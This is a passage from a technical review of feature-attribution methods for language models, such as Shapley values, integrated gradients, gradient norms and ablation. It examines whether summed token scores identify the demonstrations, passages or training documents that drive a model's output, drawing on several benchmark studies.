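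Their analysis also shows that a change to the model can affect a sum of many scores more than a single ablation. If the change alters every output $v(S)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, a whole-example ablation effect changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, because it uses only two outputs. Each Shapley value also changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, but a sum of 20 of them can change by more. Adding their separate limits gives a loose upper bound of $40\varepsilon$.

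Conditional removal can also give credit to text that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and never uses $x_2$, where both are Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. At an input where both equal 1, the expected output given only $x_2$ is 0.8, so the Shapley values are 0.6 for $x_1$ and 0.4 for $x_2$. The method can find a hidden feature in this way, through others that predict it, but a positive score therefore doesn't show that the model used the feature. A retrieved passage that the model didn't use could get a positive summed score because its words help to predict those of another passage.

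Even a perfect conditional estimate would not measure the effect of deleting a demonstration, because it replaces the demonstration with plausible ones instead of leaving the prompt with one fewer. It would measure the demonstration's effect relative to a typical demonstration.

### Deleting a whole demonstration or scattered words

Ablating a whole example probably gives the model a more familiar input than the partial texts used to compute LIME and SHAP scores. A ten-shot prompt with one demonstration removed is a nine-shot prompt, which someone might well have written, and a list of retrieved passages still looks ordinary after one is removed. Deleting the same number of tokens at random leaves fragments, such as labels without digits and digits without words.

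This advantage depends on how the example is removed. Replacing a demonstration with a long run of mask or padding tokens gives the model a kind of input it has probably rarely seen. Blocking attention while keeping the original positions, as Ye and colleagues do, leaves a gap in the position numbers. Deletion closes the gap but moves the later demonstrations to new positions, which can itself affect the output. The advantage also depends on the kind of example. A paragraph from the middle of an essay may introduce a person whom the next paragraph calls only *she*, so deleting it can leave a text that makes little sense.

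The evidence from Hase and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because they removed only random tokens. Their models had also learned to fill in scattered mask tokens during their original training, so inputs with scattered gaps may have been unusually similar to the training data. This wouldn't apply to language models without a mask token. Hase and colleagues found that deleting tokens did worse than masking them, but deletion could well do better for whole demonstrations, where it leaves a complete and grammatical prompt.

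A direct test would remove the same number of tokens either as one whole demonstration or scattered through the prompt. These removals take away different information, so comparing accuracy alone wouldn't be enough. One could also train a model on both kinds of partial prompt and compare it with an ordinary model. If the extra training improved accuracy much more for scattered gaps than for missing demonstrations, that would suggest that scattered gaps were less familiar to the ordinary model.

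## Tests in which the decisive example or document is known

Removal tests judge token scores by how the model responds to damaged text. A researcher can instead build a task in which one known piece of text determines the answer, confirm that the model can solve the task, and check whether the scores identify that piece.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) planted artificial tokens that determined the label in text classification data. They trained BERT and an older type of network on the altered texts, then tested whether attribution methods ranked the planted tokens first. The results depended on how a method turned the gradient into a token score. A norm, which is never negative, ranked the planted tokens differently from a signed product of the gradient and the embedding. One possible reason is that positive and negative terms from the coordinates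 of a single embedding cancel in the signed product, before any token scores are summed.

Planting a decisive token in the input tests whether the token scores are accurate, but not whether summing them accurately measures the importance of a whole example. Testing the sums requires planting a decisive block of text among other blocks and comparing their summed scores.

### One demonstration that settles the rule

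In the July 2025 version of their paper, Ye and colleagues use six tasks. One is associative recall, the task in the ten-shot prompt with *they*, where the model only has to copy the right digit. In the other five, nearly all the demonstrations fit two rules, and a single decisive demonstration shows which rule is correct.

| Task | The two rules | Ambiguous demonstration | Decisive demonstration |
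|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Copy the third letter, or copy the odd one out | a a b a → b | k i k k → k or i |
| Add-or-multiply | Add two letters, or double the number of letters | aa → aaaa | vvv → five or six letters |
| Verb-object | True if the verb is *like*, or if the object is a city | like [city] → True | like [animal] → True or False |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in *-ing*, or if the first word is *The* | The [noun] [verb]-ing → True | A [noun] [verb]-ing → True or False |
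| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective, or if the sentence is in title case | The [Noun] Was [Adjective] → True | The [noun] was [adjective] → True or False |

The prompts contain 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. The decisive one can appear anywhere except first, because the demonstration after it would then settle the rule instead. Each task has 360 questions, and in the five tasks with two rules, each rule is correct for half of the questions.

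Ye and colleagues tested six Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned nearly all of them on each task, then analysed only the questions the models answered correctly. Before fine-tuning, the models showed similar patterns but were less accurate on the last three tasks in the table.

The experiment scored each demonstration by adding up its token scores from one of three methods: the gradient norm, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros. Its erasure method was whole-example ablation. It did not test LIME or SHAP, so it provides no direct evidence about sums of those scores.

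Erasure did best overall. Among the gradient methods, the summed gradient norm usually did best, especially when Ye and colleagues counted first or second place as a success. Summed integrated gradients had the lowest accuracy of the three on all six tasks. No method worked well on verb-object, tense-article or pos-title, and some frequently failed even on associative recall.

One simpler approach, choosing the demonstration whose spelling was most similar to the question and its answer, was a fairly strong baseline, though the gradient norm often beat it. Another, asking the model which demonstration had helped most, worked well for associative recall in the larger models.

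The gradient methods tended to get worse as the models got larger, so the results may not hold for current models, which can be far larger than 27 billion parameters. Longer prompts did not reduce their accuracy for Gemma-2-2B. It stayed the same or improved as the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 100, even though the chance of guessing the decisive one fell from 10% to 1%. The model's own answers about which demonstration had helped became less accurate over the same range.

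The position of the decisive demonstration also affected the scores. On verb-object, erasure and the gradient norm did better when it came early, while on associative recall, integrated gradients did better when it came late. A method biased toward one end of the prompt can rank the wrong demonstration first even if it is otherwise accurate.

### Whether the sum is at fault

All three gradient methods used the same sum, so their different results must come from the token scores or from how those scores respond to summing. Positive and negative scores inside the decisive demonstration may have cancelled under integrated gradients, which did worst. The gradient norm, which did best, avoids this problem because its scores are never negative.

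Taking the maximum token score instead of the sum left the overall trend unchanged. If cancellation between tokens were the main problem, this change should have helped integrated gradients considerably, so the result counts against blaming the sum alone. Cancellation between the coordinates of a single token could still be a problem, because it happens before the maximum is taken. Ye and colleagues did not test sums of absolute token scores, which would not remove cancellation within a token either.

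The paper's other alternative, "coalition" attribution, scores the average of a demonstration's token embeddings. It doesn't compute a group Shapley value, although the name suggests one, because a coalition in game theory is a set of players who join together. Averaging mixes the embeddings of *they*, 6 and the labels, and loses their order. The small change in results is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the demonstrations were the players.

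For integrated gradients, there is a more natural way to treat a demonstration as one unit, and it requires no new experiment. Give the demonstration $E$ a single switch $z_E$ that moves all its embeddings together from the baseline to their real values. By the chain rule, its score is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_E}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \sum_{i \in E} (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_{i \in E} \phi_i,$$

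which is exactly the summed token score. Replacing tokens with whole demonstrations in this way can't improve integrated gradients, because it gives the same number.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the path between a blank prompt and the real one. Halfway along it, the embeddings may no longer represent the same task, so the gradients collected there may be weak evidence of how the model solves it.

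A difference in the setup could also have contributed. Integrated gradients was used to explain the probability of the correct answer alone, while erasure, the gradient norm and the gradient multiplied by the input were used to explain that probability minus the probability of the foil (the answer under the rival rule).

For example, suppose the ambiguous demonstrations teach the model only to answer "True" or "False", which raises the probability of each from 0 to 0.5. The decisive demonstration then raises the correct answer's probability to 1 and lowers the foil's to 0. Half of the rise in the correct answer's probability comes from learning the format, so integrated gradients must divide that half among demonstrations that don't settle the rule. The difference between the two probabilities stays at 0 until the decisive demonstration raises it to 1.

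Subtracting the foil probably matters much less for the other methods. At the full prompt, nearly all the probability is on the two candidate answers, so the difference is about $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. Using the difference therefore roughly doubles every score without changing the ranking. But integrated gradients follows the output back to a blank prompt, where the model may favour neither answer. Running it on the difference would show how much of its poor result comes from not subtracting the foil.

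For Gemma-2-2B, a baseline of zeros gave higher accuracy than one of padding tokens on all six tasks. If changing the baseline only added the same amount to every token score, it would mostly affect how demonstrations of different lengths compare, and most of the demonstrations here are similar in length. The advantage of zeros therefore probably comes from how the model responds along the path from the baseline to the input, and it may not carry over to other models.

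### Whether the prompts test length bias

These prompts are a poor test of length bias, because most of the demonstrations are nearly equal in length.

Add-or-multiply is the exception, which complicates its results. Adding two letters and doubling the number of letters give the same output only when the input has two letters, so every ambiguous demonstration has two letters before the arrow and four after it, for a total of six. The decisive demonstration must have a different length. Its total is eight or nine letters if its input has three, and three or four if its input has one.

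Suppose every letter is one token and has the same gradient norm. The sum then ranks the decisive demonstration first if it is the longest and last if it is the shortest, regardless of how the model used it. Tokenizers may merge repeated letters, which would weaken this effect. Ye and colleagues don't report separate results for long and short decisive demonstrations, though their existing data would allow this simple test of length bias. Using the maximum instead of the sum gave similar overall results, which suggests that length wasn't the main reason the gradient norm succeeded.

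### When erasing the decisive demonstration changes nothing

The design favours erasure, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because the rule becomes ambiguous only when the decisive demonstration is removed. Erasure's high accuracy therefore mostly shows that the tasks work, and its failures are more informative than its successes.

Ye and colleagues measured how often Gemma-2-2B followed each rule when the decisive demonstration was missing. On four of the five tasks, erasure ranked that demonstration first only about half the time.

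| Task | Accuracy without the decisive demonstration, by correct rule | Erasure ranks it first | Erasure ranks it first or second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% if position, 0.5% if odd one out | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add-or-multiply | 34.5% if add, 65.5% if multiply | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb-object | 100% if verb | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% if tense, 2.0% if article | 50.0% | 52.5% |
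| Pos-title | 68.5% if adjective, 31.5% if title case | 51.1% | 59.0% |

On linear-or-distinct, the model nearly always copied the third letter when the demonstrations were ambiguous. When copying the third letter was the correct rule, erasing the decisive demonstration hardly changed the answer, so erasure scores gave little basis for ranking it above the others.

A simple calculation fits these numbers fairly well. The model's default rule is wrong half the time. If erasure always ranked the decisive demonstration first in those cases and ranked the ten demonstrations at random in the rest, the decisive one would come first in $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 55\%$ of questions and first or second in $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$. The four low rows range from 5 points below to 1 point above the first figure, and from 1 to 7.5 points below the second.

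Pos-title and add-or-multiply have similar splits between the two rules but very different erasure results, possibly because the model's confidence on individual questions differed. If the model gave the two answers probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65 without the decisive demonstration, erasing it would lower the probability of the correct answer from nearly 1, whichever answer was correct, and erasure could detect the drop. If the model instead chose one rule with near certainty on each question, but not always the same rule, it would be right half the time without the demonstration, and erasure would miss the demonstration's importance in those cases. The published accuracies don't distinguish these two patterns, but the model's probabilities would.

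Ye and colleagues count these cases as failures of erasure, which is fair if the goal is to identify the demonstration that logically settles the rule. But erasure correctly measured the effect of deleting that demonstration, because the model could make its prediction without it. A summed score that ranked it first would count as a success in this test and still disagree with ablation. The accuracies therefore measure agreement with the task's design, not agreement between summed scores and net effects.

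### Adding a chain of thought

Ye and colleagues also ran add-or-multiply with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used an instruction-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, scored only the final answer token, and ranked the demonstrations by their scores. They also measured the share of attribution that went to the reasoning text. By chance, the decisive demonstration would rank first 10% of the time and first or second 20% of the time.

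| Method and rule | First | First or second | Share on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm, sum | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Gradient norm, maximum | 14.5% | 33.3% | 19.2% |
| Gradient times input, sum | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Gradient times input, maximum | 9.9% | 31.2% | 23.1% |
| Integrated gradients, sum | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |
| Integrated gradients, maximum | 9.9% | 22.3% | 7.5% |

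Erasure fell to about the level of chance, probably because it deletes a demonstration but leaves the model's written reasoning in place. If the model has already written that the rule is to add two, it can work out the final answer from that sentence. The demonstration's effect on the last token may actually be close to zero when the reasoning is held fixed. Measuring its effect on the whole process would require deleting the demonstration and letting the model write its reasoning again.

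Ye and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm still does best. It most often ranked the decisive demonstration first or second, but when token scores were summed, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked it first slightly more often. With at most 360 questions, an accuracy near 10% has a standard error of at least 1.6 percentage points, so most of the first-place results are hard to distinguish from chance.

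This version of the task also removes the length clue. It states the number of letters instead of repeating them, as in "saw, 2" followed by "saw, 4", so the decisive demonstration is about as long as the others. Some of the decline in the gradient norm could come from this change rather than from the reasoning. The model is also different, which makes the decline harder to interpret.

The choice of rule can matter a lot when blocks differ greatly in length, as the last column shows. For integrated gradients, the share of the reasoning text fell from 42.9% with the sum to 7.5% with the maximum, while the accuracy for demonstrations barely changed. The reasoning is presumably much longer than any demonstration, so adding up many small scores raises its total more.

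### Training documents that state an invented fact

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, a test in which document length does vary. It covers *training data attribution*, the task of identifying which documents in a model's training data led it to give an answer. Those documents aren't in the prompt, so the results apply to prompts only by analogy.

The tests used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on invented facts that it couldn't have learned anywhere else. In one task, a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. In the other, a rule sends objects to one of two queues according to a single property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap. Between 1 and 50 documents state each fact in different words. The test questions use phrasing that appears in none of these documents.

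Some versions of the function task add a distractor for every real document. Each distractor is a single line that has the same form as the test question and ends in the correct value, but is about a different function. Distractors are about 12 tokens long, while the real documents average around 240 to 270.

The attribution methods compare two gradients. One describes how the model's parameters should change to improve its answer to the question, and the other describes how they should change to improve its predictions of the document's text. The simplest method, Grad-Dot, takes their dot product. The document's gradient is an average over its tokens, so the document's score is exactly the average of its token contributions. Yu and colleagues measure *recall*. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of those documents that appear among the 50 highest-scoring ones.

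Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one fine-tuned model, trained with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Averaging all token contributions gave a recall of 0.01, the same as a random ranking. Averaging only each document's ten highest contributions raised recall to 0.30. Changing only the loss function raised it to 0.35, and making both changes raised it to 1.00.

The change of loss matters because of how confident the model is about each token. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the next token, $-\log p$. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. The gradients of the two losses are related by

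$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

After training on a fact, the model may assign a probability of 0.99 to the value that the function returns. The usual loss then multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. It multiplies the gradient of an uninformative word with a probability of 0.2 by 0.8, so that word gets 80 times the weight. In the function task without distractors, the log-odds loss placed the tokens that state the answer among the ten highest contributions 5 to 11 times as often as their frequency would suggest.

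Across six methods, the two changes together raised recall by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points. These combined gains don't show how much selecting the strongest tokens contributed.

### Averages, sums and the strongest tokens

Yu and colleagues also report recall for each combination of loss and aggregation rule, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. The results below are for the function task with 50 facts. The EK-FAC method also corrects for the curvature of the training loss.

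| Loss and rule | Grad-Dot, no distractors | Grad-Dot, with distractors | EK-FAC, no distractors | EK-FAC, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, mean | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Usual loss, sum | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Usual loss, ten highest | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Log-odds, mean | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds, sum | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Log-odds, ten highest | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

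Without distractors, the documents have similar lengths, and the mean and the sum give the same recall. With distractors, their recall differs widely. For Grad-Dot with the log-odds loss, recall is 0.05 with the mean and 0.85 with the sum. The mean divides a real document's total by about 240 and a distractor's by about 12, so a token in a distractor counts about 20 times as much as one in a real document.

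This is strong evidence against averaging when lengths differ greatly, but much weaker evidence against summing, since summing alone recovered most of the lost recall. For EK-FAC with the log-odds loss, switching from the sum to the ten highest contributions raised recall by only 0.01.

The results also suggest that dilution was only part of the problem, because the important contributions were too small to begin with. For Grad-Dot without distractors, selecting the ten highest contributions under the usual loss raised recall from 0.07 to 0.12, while changing the loss and keeping the mean raised it to 0.99. Selection helped EK-FAC more, raising its recall from 0.59 to 0.89 under the usual loss.

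The queue task was harder. With the log-odds loss and the ten highest contributions, average recall was 0.31 for Grad-Dot and 0.55 for EK-FAC. The best number of tokens to keep was also larger, which suggests that the evidence is spread over more tokens. In one case, switching to the log-odds loss was enough to move a relevant document from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12, because it shifted credit from item names to the words for the queues.

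BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, had a recall of 1.00 on the queue task and 0.96 on the function task with distractors. The names of the invented functions and properties are such strong clues that a method can score well on these tasks without tracing anything the model learned.

Some distractors may also be relevant to the answer. The distractors use the wording of the test question, which the real documents never do, so they may teach the model how to complete that kind of sentence. Models trained without the distractors answered at least as accurately on average, so the model doesn't need that help, but a training document can still influence an answer without stating the fact behind it.

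Length affects means and sums in the same way for prompts, because the effect depends only on arithmetic. Changing the loss doesn't have the same effect on prompts. In training data attribution, the model tries to predict each document token, and its confidence varies from token to token. In a prompt, all the token scores explain the same output, so a factor that reflects confidence in that output multiplies every gradient equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

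### Annotated documents and the effect of retraining

Yu and colleagues then tried their changes on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark with about 1.56 million training examples drawn from encyclopedia-style sentences and annotations marking which examples state each fact. They removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained a 300-million-parameter model eight times and measured how much its accuracy fell on 50 facts. They used this test in place of recall, and it is much closer to ablation.

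After the removal of 11,522 examples, the largest number they tried, accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Loss and rule | Grad-Dot | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss, all tokens | 7 points | 30 points |
| Usual loss, ten highest | 12 points | 34 points |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 22 points | 44 points |
| Log-odds, ten highest | 23 points | 46 points |

The log-odds loss helped both methods. With this loss, selecting the strongest tokens added only one or two points, and with 5,000 examples removed it made Grad-Dot worse, lowering the drop from 22 points to 16. These training examples are short, so they probably contain fewer irrelevant tokens to dilute the signal.

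The annotations were a poor guide to the effect of removal. Removing all 11,522 examples that stated one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. EK-FAC's best selection of the same size included 28% of those examples but lowered accuracy by 46 points. Some of the other examples in that selection seem to have taught the model the general form of an answer, because accuracy also fell by about 14 points on other facts of the same kind but barely changed on facts of different kinds.

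So the text that states the answer and the text whose removal changes the answer can be largely different. Recall on the invented facts tests whether a method finds the text that states the answer. Similarly, Ye and colleagues' accuracies test whether it finds the demonstration that logically settles the rule. Neither test can replace directly comparing the method's scores with the effects of removing text.

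### Which of two passages the model used

Sun and colleagues infer which passage was decisive from the model's own answer. Their prompts contain passages with false claims, and they keep only the questions for which the passage contradicts the model's answer from memory. For example, one passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara and another places them in Calgary. If the model answers "Calgary", it presumably used the second passage, so token scores should be higher for that passage. In another version, one of the passages is about an unrelated subject.

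The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. The token scores came from integrated gradients with a padding baseline, from replacing one token at a time with padding, and from the weights of one *attention head*, a component that controls which earlier tokens the model draws on. A new method, MechLight, finds the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer and uses that head's weights as token scores.

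The framework takes the few highest-scoring tokens (five in the main results) and compares the average rank of each passage's tokens among them, rather than summing token scores. This can give a different result from a sum. Suppose the first passage has tokens ranked 1 and 5, with scores of 1.0 and 0.3, and the second has tokens ranked 2, 3 and 4, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Both passages have an average rank of 3, but their sums are 1.3 and 2.4.

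By this measure, integrated gradients and plain attention hardly distinguished the passage the model used from the one it didn't. Replacing single tokens worked better, but results varied widely between models and datasets. MechLight did best overall, but it has an advantage because it requires the rival answer and chooses its attention head according to which passage the model's answer came from.

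Sun and colleagues also checked how well the five highest scores in each passage predicted which passage the model had used. MechLight's scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty and single-token replacement removed 17.9%. Integrated gradients and attention also left most of it. The framework doesn't compute sums, but a sum of five scores can't contain more information than the five scores, so adding up each passage's five highest integrated gradients scores would not have identified the right passage reliably. A sum over all the tokens might do better, since it includes scores that this test leaves out.

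Integrated gradients was much better at finding the answer word. Sun and colleagues average the reciprocal of that word's rank, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. With two conflicting passages, integrated gradients averaged 0.436, compared with 0.526 for MechLight and 0.162 for attention. A method can therefore give a high score to the word the model copied and still fail to show which passage mattered. Perhaps *Ankara* and *Calgary* both score highly because they compete to be the answer, but the averages don't show whether this happened.

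When methods missed the answer word in longer passages, they often highlighted names or descriptions next to it. This counts as an error in a test of single words but would not distort the passage's summed score. Other misses, such as high scores for punctuation, stock openings or words in the question, would distort it.

All four methods showed a position bias with long passages. Integrated gradients and single-token replacement tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The biases remained when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so they don't depend on the passages' content. They could come from the models, the methods or both.

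Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because of its settings. Sun and colleagues used 10 integration steps, half the lowest number that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient for most of their networks. They also used a padding baseline, which did worse than a zero baseline in Ye and colleagues' tests. Repeating the experiment with more steps and a zero baseline would show whether the method itself fails at this task. Reporting each passage's summed score alongside the effect of deleting the whole passage would also allow a direct comparison.

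## Comparisons with ablation on language model prompts

On ordinary prompts, ablation ranks pieces of text differently from the gradient and attention scores that researchers have compared with it. This is limited evidence about summed scores, because nearly all the gradient scores in these comparisons are norms, which are never negative and so cannot cancel within a sentence. Four of the studies below use removal as their standard, but none adds up integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP scores over the tokens of a passage and compares the total with the effect of removing that passage. They do test two related sums, one of the effects of removing single sentences in a paragraph and one of token scores that a method has learned from ablations.

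The prompts contain news articles, encyclopedia pages, search results and scientific papers, with a request to summarise the text or answer a question about it.

### Measuring agreement with ablation

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the parts of a text that caused a model to write a given statement. A sentence can cause a statement without supporting it, for example when the model misreads the sentence and writes something false. They usually split the text into sentences and remove a sentence by deleting its tokens.

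ContextCite is a regression method like LIME that treats each sentence as one feature. It deletes each sentence with probability one half, repeats this 32 to 256 times, and fits a linear formula to the log-odds of the model's original response. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero.

They evaluate it with two measures. The *top-k log-probability drop* removes the $k$ highest-scoring sentences $E_1, \dots, E_k$ together and records how much less likely the original response $R$ becomes:

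$$\log p(R \mid N) - \log p\big(R \mid N \setminus (E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_k)\big).$$

A larger drop is better. At $k = 1$ no method can beat leave-one-out, which by definition picks the sentence whose removal causes the largest drop. At $k = 3$ or 5 leave-one-out can lose, for instance when two sentences state the same fact. Because the measure counts sentences rather than words, a method that favours long sentences deletes more text.

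The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) tests sums of sentence scores. Each trial keeps a random set of sentences in the prompt, adds up their scores, and records the probability of the original response. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these sums and probabilities, so it compares only their order. Like the correlations reported for sensitivity-n, it ignores scale. But each sum covers the sentences kept in the prompt, not the tokens within one sentence.

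A method can have a high LDS and still predict poorly the effect of ablating a whole example. HotpotQA is a dataset whose questions need facts from two of about ten short passages, and its prompts average 42 sentences. Each random trial keeps about 21 of them. The chance that a trial removes exactly one sentence is about one in a hundred billion, so the LDS almost never measures the effect of removing one sentence and keeping the rest.

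A few decisive sentences can also produce a high LDS by themselves. In one of Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues' examples, a text about Antarctica has 98 sentences, and two of them account for most of the response. The trials fall into four clusters, according to which of the two sentences they keep. If the clusters are equal in size and don't overlap, a method that orders them correctly and is random within each one gets a correlation of

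$$1 - \frac{1}{4^2} \approx 0.94.$$

With one decisive sentence and two clusters, the figure is 0.75. A method could therefore score 0.94 without any information about the other 96 sentences.

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) judge other methods against exact leave-one-out. Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute on a large model because every sentence needs its own run, and AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for approximating it. For each prompt, they compute the exact leave-one-out effects and use a statistical outlier test to find the sentences with unusually large ones. They then measure how high another method ranks those sentences, using *mean average precision* (mAP). If a prompt has two outliers and a method ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, and the average is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of these averages over all prompts. The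 order of the other sentences does not affect it.

Each group evaluates its method with a measure that favours it. ContextCite is fitted to texts with half of their sentences missing, and the LDS tests it on such texts. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and the mAP compares it with leave-one-out. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT can match ContextCite's accuracy with orders of magnitude less computation, but they measure accuracy in finding leave-one-out outliers, and ContextCite's regression is not designed to estimate leave-one-out effects. If two sentences raise the log-odds by 1 only when both are present, removing either one lowers the log-odds by 1, while an unpenalised regression on texts with a random half of the sentences removed gives each a coefficient of ½.

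### Gradient norms, attention and one signed score

A third study, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), introduces AT2, a method that turns attention weights into token scores. The three studies used similar gradient baselines but combined the tokens in different ways.

| Method under test | Models explained | Pieces of text | Gradient score of a piece | Standard |
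|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Llama-3 (8B and 70B), Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini | Sentences; words in one test | Sum of the absolute values of all gradient coordinates ($\ell_1$ norm) | Top-1, top-3 and top-5 drop; LDS |
| AttriBoT | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B | Sentences; paragraphs of scientific papers | Square root of the sum of squared coordinates (Frobenius norm) | mAP against leave-one-out outliers |
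| AT2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Tokens and sentences | Sum of the tokens' $\ell_1$ norms | Top-5 drop; LDS |

The ContextCite experiments used up to 1,000 prompts from each dataset, including HotpotQA, CNN/Daily Mail news articles and TyDi QA encyclopedia questions. With only 32 random deletions per response, ContextCite matched or beat the gradient norm, attention and a measure of sentence similarity on both standards. Liu and colleagues likewise found that their approximations gave a better trade-off between computation and accuracy than these baselines for the Llama model on all three of their datasets. So the sentences with the largest gradient norms are often not the ones whose removal changes the response most.

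Attention agreed with ablation more closely for some models than for others. Summing the average attention on a sentence's tokens worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. In the AttriBoT experiments, attention's mAP was about 10 points higher with Qwen 2.5 72B than with Llama 3.1 70B.

The rules in the fourth column depend on length differently. If every token's gradient has the same size, the $\ell_1$ norm grows in proportion to the number of tokens $n$, and the Frobenius norm grows with $\sqrt{n}$. A 40-token sentence would then score four times as high as a 10-token sentence under the $\ell_1$ norm and twice as high under the Frobenius norm. In the ContextCite experiments, an $\ell_2$ norm did slightly worse than the $\ell_1$ norm. If that $\ell_2$ norm covered all the tokens of a sentence, it is the Frobenius norm, and the $\ell_1$ norm's stronger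 dependence on length did no visible harm. This is weak evidence about length bias, because a method can increase its top-$k$ drop by favoring long sentences.

One baseline in the ContextCite experiments, the gradient multiplied by the input, gives signed scores, and it did worse than the gradient norm. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues describe it as the dot product of gradients and embeddings. Over a whole sentence, that dot product equals the signed sum of the token scores, so this is probably the closest of these results to a test of signed gradient sums on natural prompts.

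Summing the token scores may not have caused the poor result, because the gradient at the full prompt can be near zero even for a token that matters, as with the flat function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate integrated gradients. Integrated gradients could do better here, though it did worse than the gradient multiplied by the input in Ye and colleagues' few-shot tests.

The missing comparison would need little new work because these experiments already include the effect of removing each sentence. It would require computing integrated gradients for the same responses, summing the signed scores within each sentence, and correlating the sums with the removal effects within each prompt. The same data would show whether the mean, the sum of absolute values or the maximum agrees better with the removal effects.

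### Adding the effects of single sentences

The strongest result in favour of adding scores comes from one of AttriBoT's shortcuts. To avoid testing every sentence in a long text, the shortcut first removes one whole paragraph at a time, keeps the few paragraphs with the largest effects, and then removes one sentence at a time from those paragraphs. This works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects.

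Using Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues compared the change in the response's log-probability after removing a whole paragraph with the sum of the changes after removing each of its sentences separately. The Pearson correlation was 0.97. Their sample had 1,000 prompts with an average of 9.9 paragraphs and 41.2 sentences, or about four sentences per paragraph.

This result concerns the sum of ablation effects, not of gradient or SHAP scores, and its units are sentences, not tokens. The interaction terms $m(T)$ from the earlier proofs show what it does test. Let $c(T)$ be the number of sentences of paragraph $E$ that contain at least one token of $T$. Removing these sentences one at a time counts the term $c(T)$ times, while removing the paragraph counts it once. The sum of the sentence effects therefore exceeds the paragraph's effect by

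$$\sum_{T \cap E \neq \varnothing} \big(c(T) - 1\big)\, m(T).$$

An interaction between one sentence of the paragraph and any amount of text elsewhere has $c(T) = 1$, so it causes no error. Only interactions between sentences of the same paragraph cause an error. With summed Shapley values, interactions inside the paragraph cause no error, but those that cross its boundary do.

Suppose that, for a HotpotQA question, a sentence in paragraph A and a sentence in paragraph B together raise the log-probability of the answer by 6, but neither raises it alone. Removing A's sentence lowers it by 6, and so does removing all of A, so the sentence and paragraph effects agree. But the summed Shapley value of A is 3 if each sentence contributes the same number of tokens to the interaction. A correlation of 0.97 between sentence and paragraph effects can therefore occur even when summed SHAP scores are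 wrong by half.

The result also wouldn't carry over to the effects of removing single tokens. In the nine-against-one case, those effects added up to 9, while removing the whole example had an effect of 1. A fact usually involves several tokens of a sentence, but often only one sentence of a paragraph.

### Whether a few large values explain the 0.97

The mix of distractors and relevant paragraphs in a HotpotQA prompt could explain much of the Pearson correlation. Most of the paragraphs are distractors, so their effects should be near zero by either measurement, and the few relevant ones should have large effects. The correlation depends mostly on the large values.

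Imagine that each prompt has two relevant paragraphs out of ten, both with an effect of 5 by either measurement. Let the effects of the other eight vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.39, and let the two measurements be completely unrelated for these eight. Over many prompts, the covariance is 4, each variance is about 4.12, and the correlation is

$$\frac{4}{4.12} \approx 0.97.$$

The sum of sentence effects would then separate the relevant paragraphs from the distractors but would not help rank the distractors. This hardly matters for finding the most important paragraph, but it matters more for dropping the least useful half of a prompt or working out whether a minor passage helped or hurt.

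The comparison also pools the paragraphs from all the prompts. Some responses depend on the context much more than others, and a prompt with large effects by one measurement tends to have large effects by the other. These differences between prompts can raise the overall correlation without improving the rankings within any single prompt.

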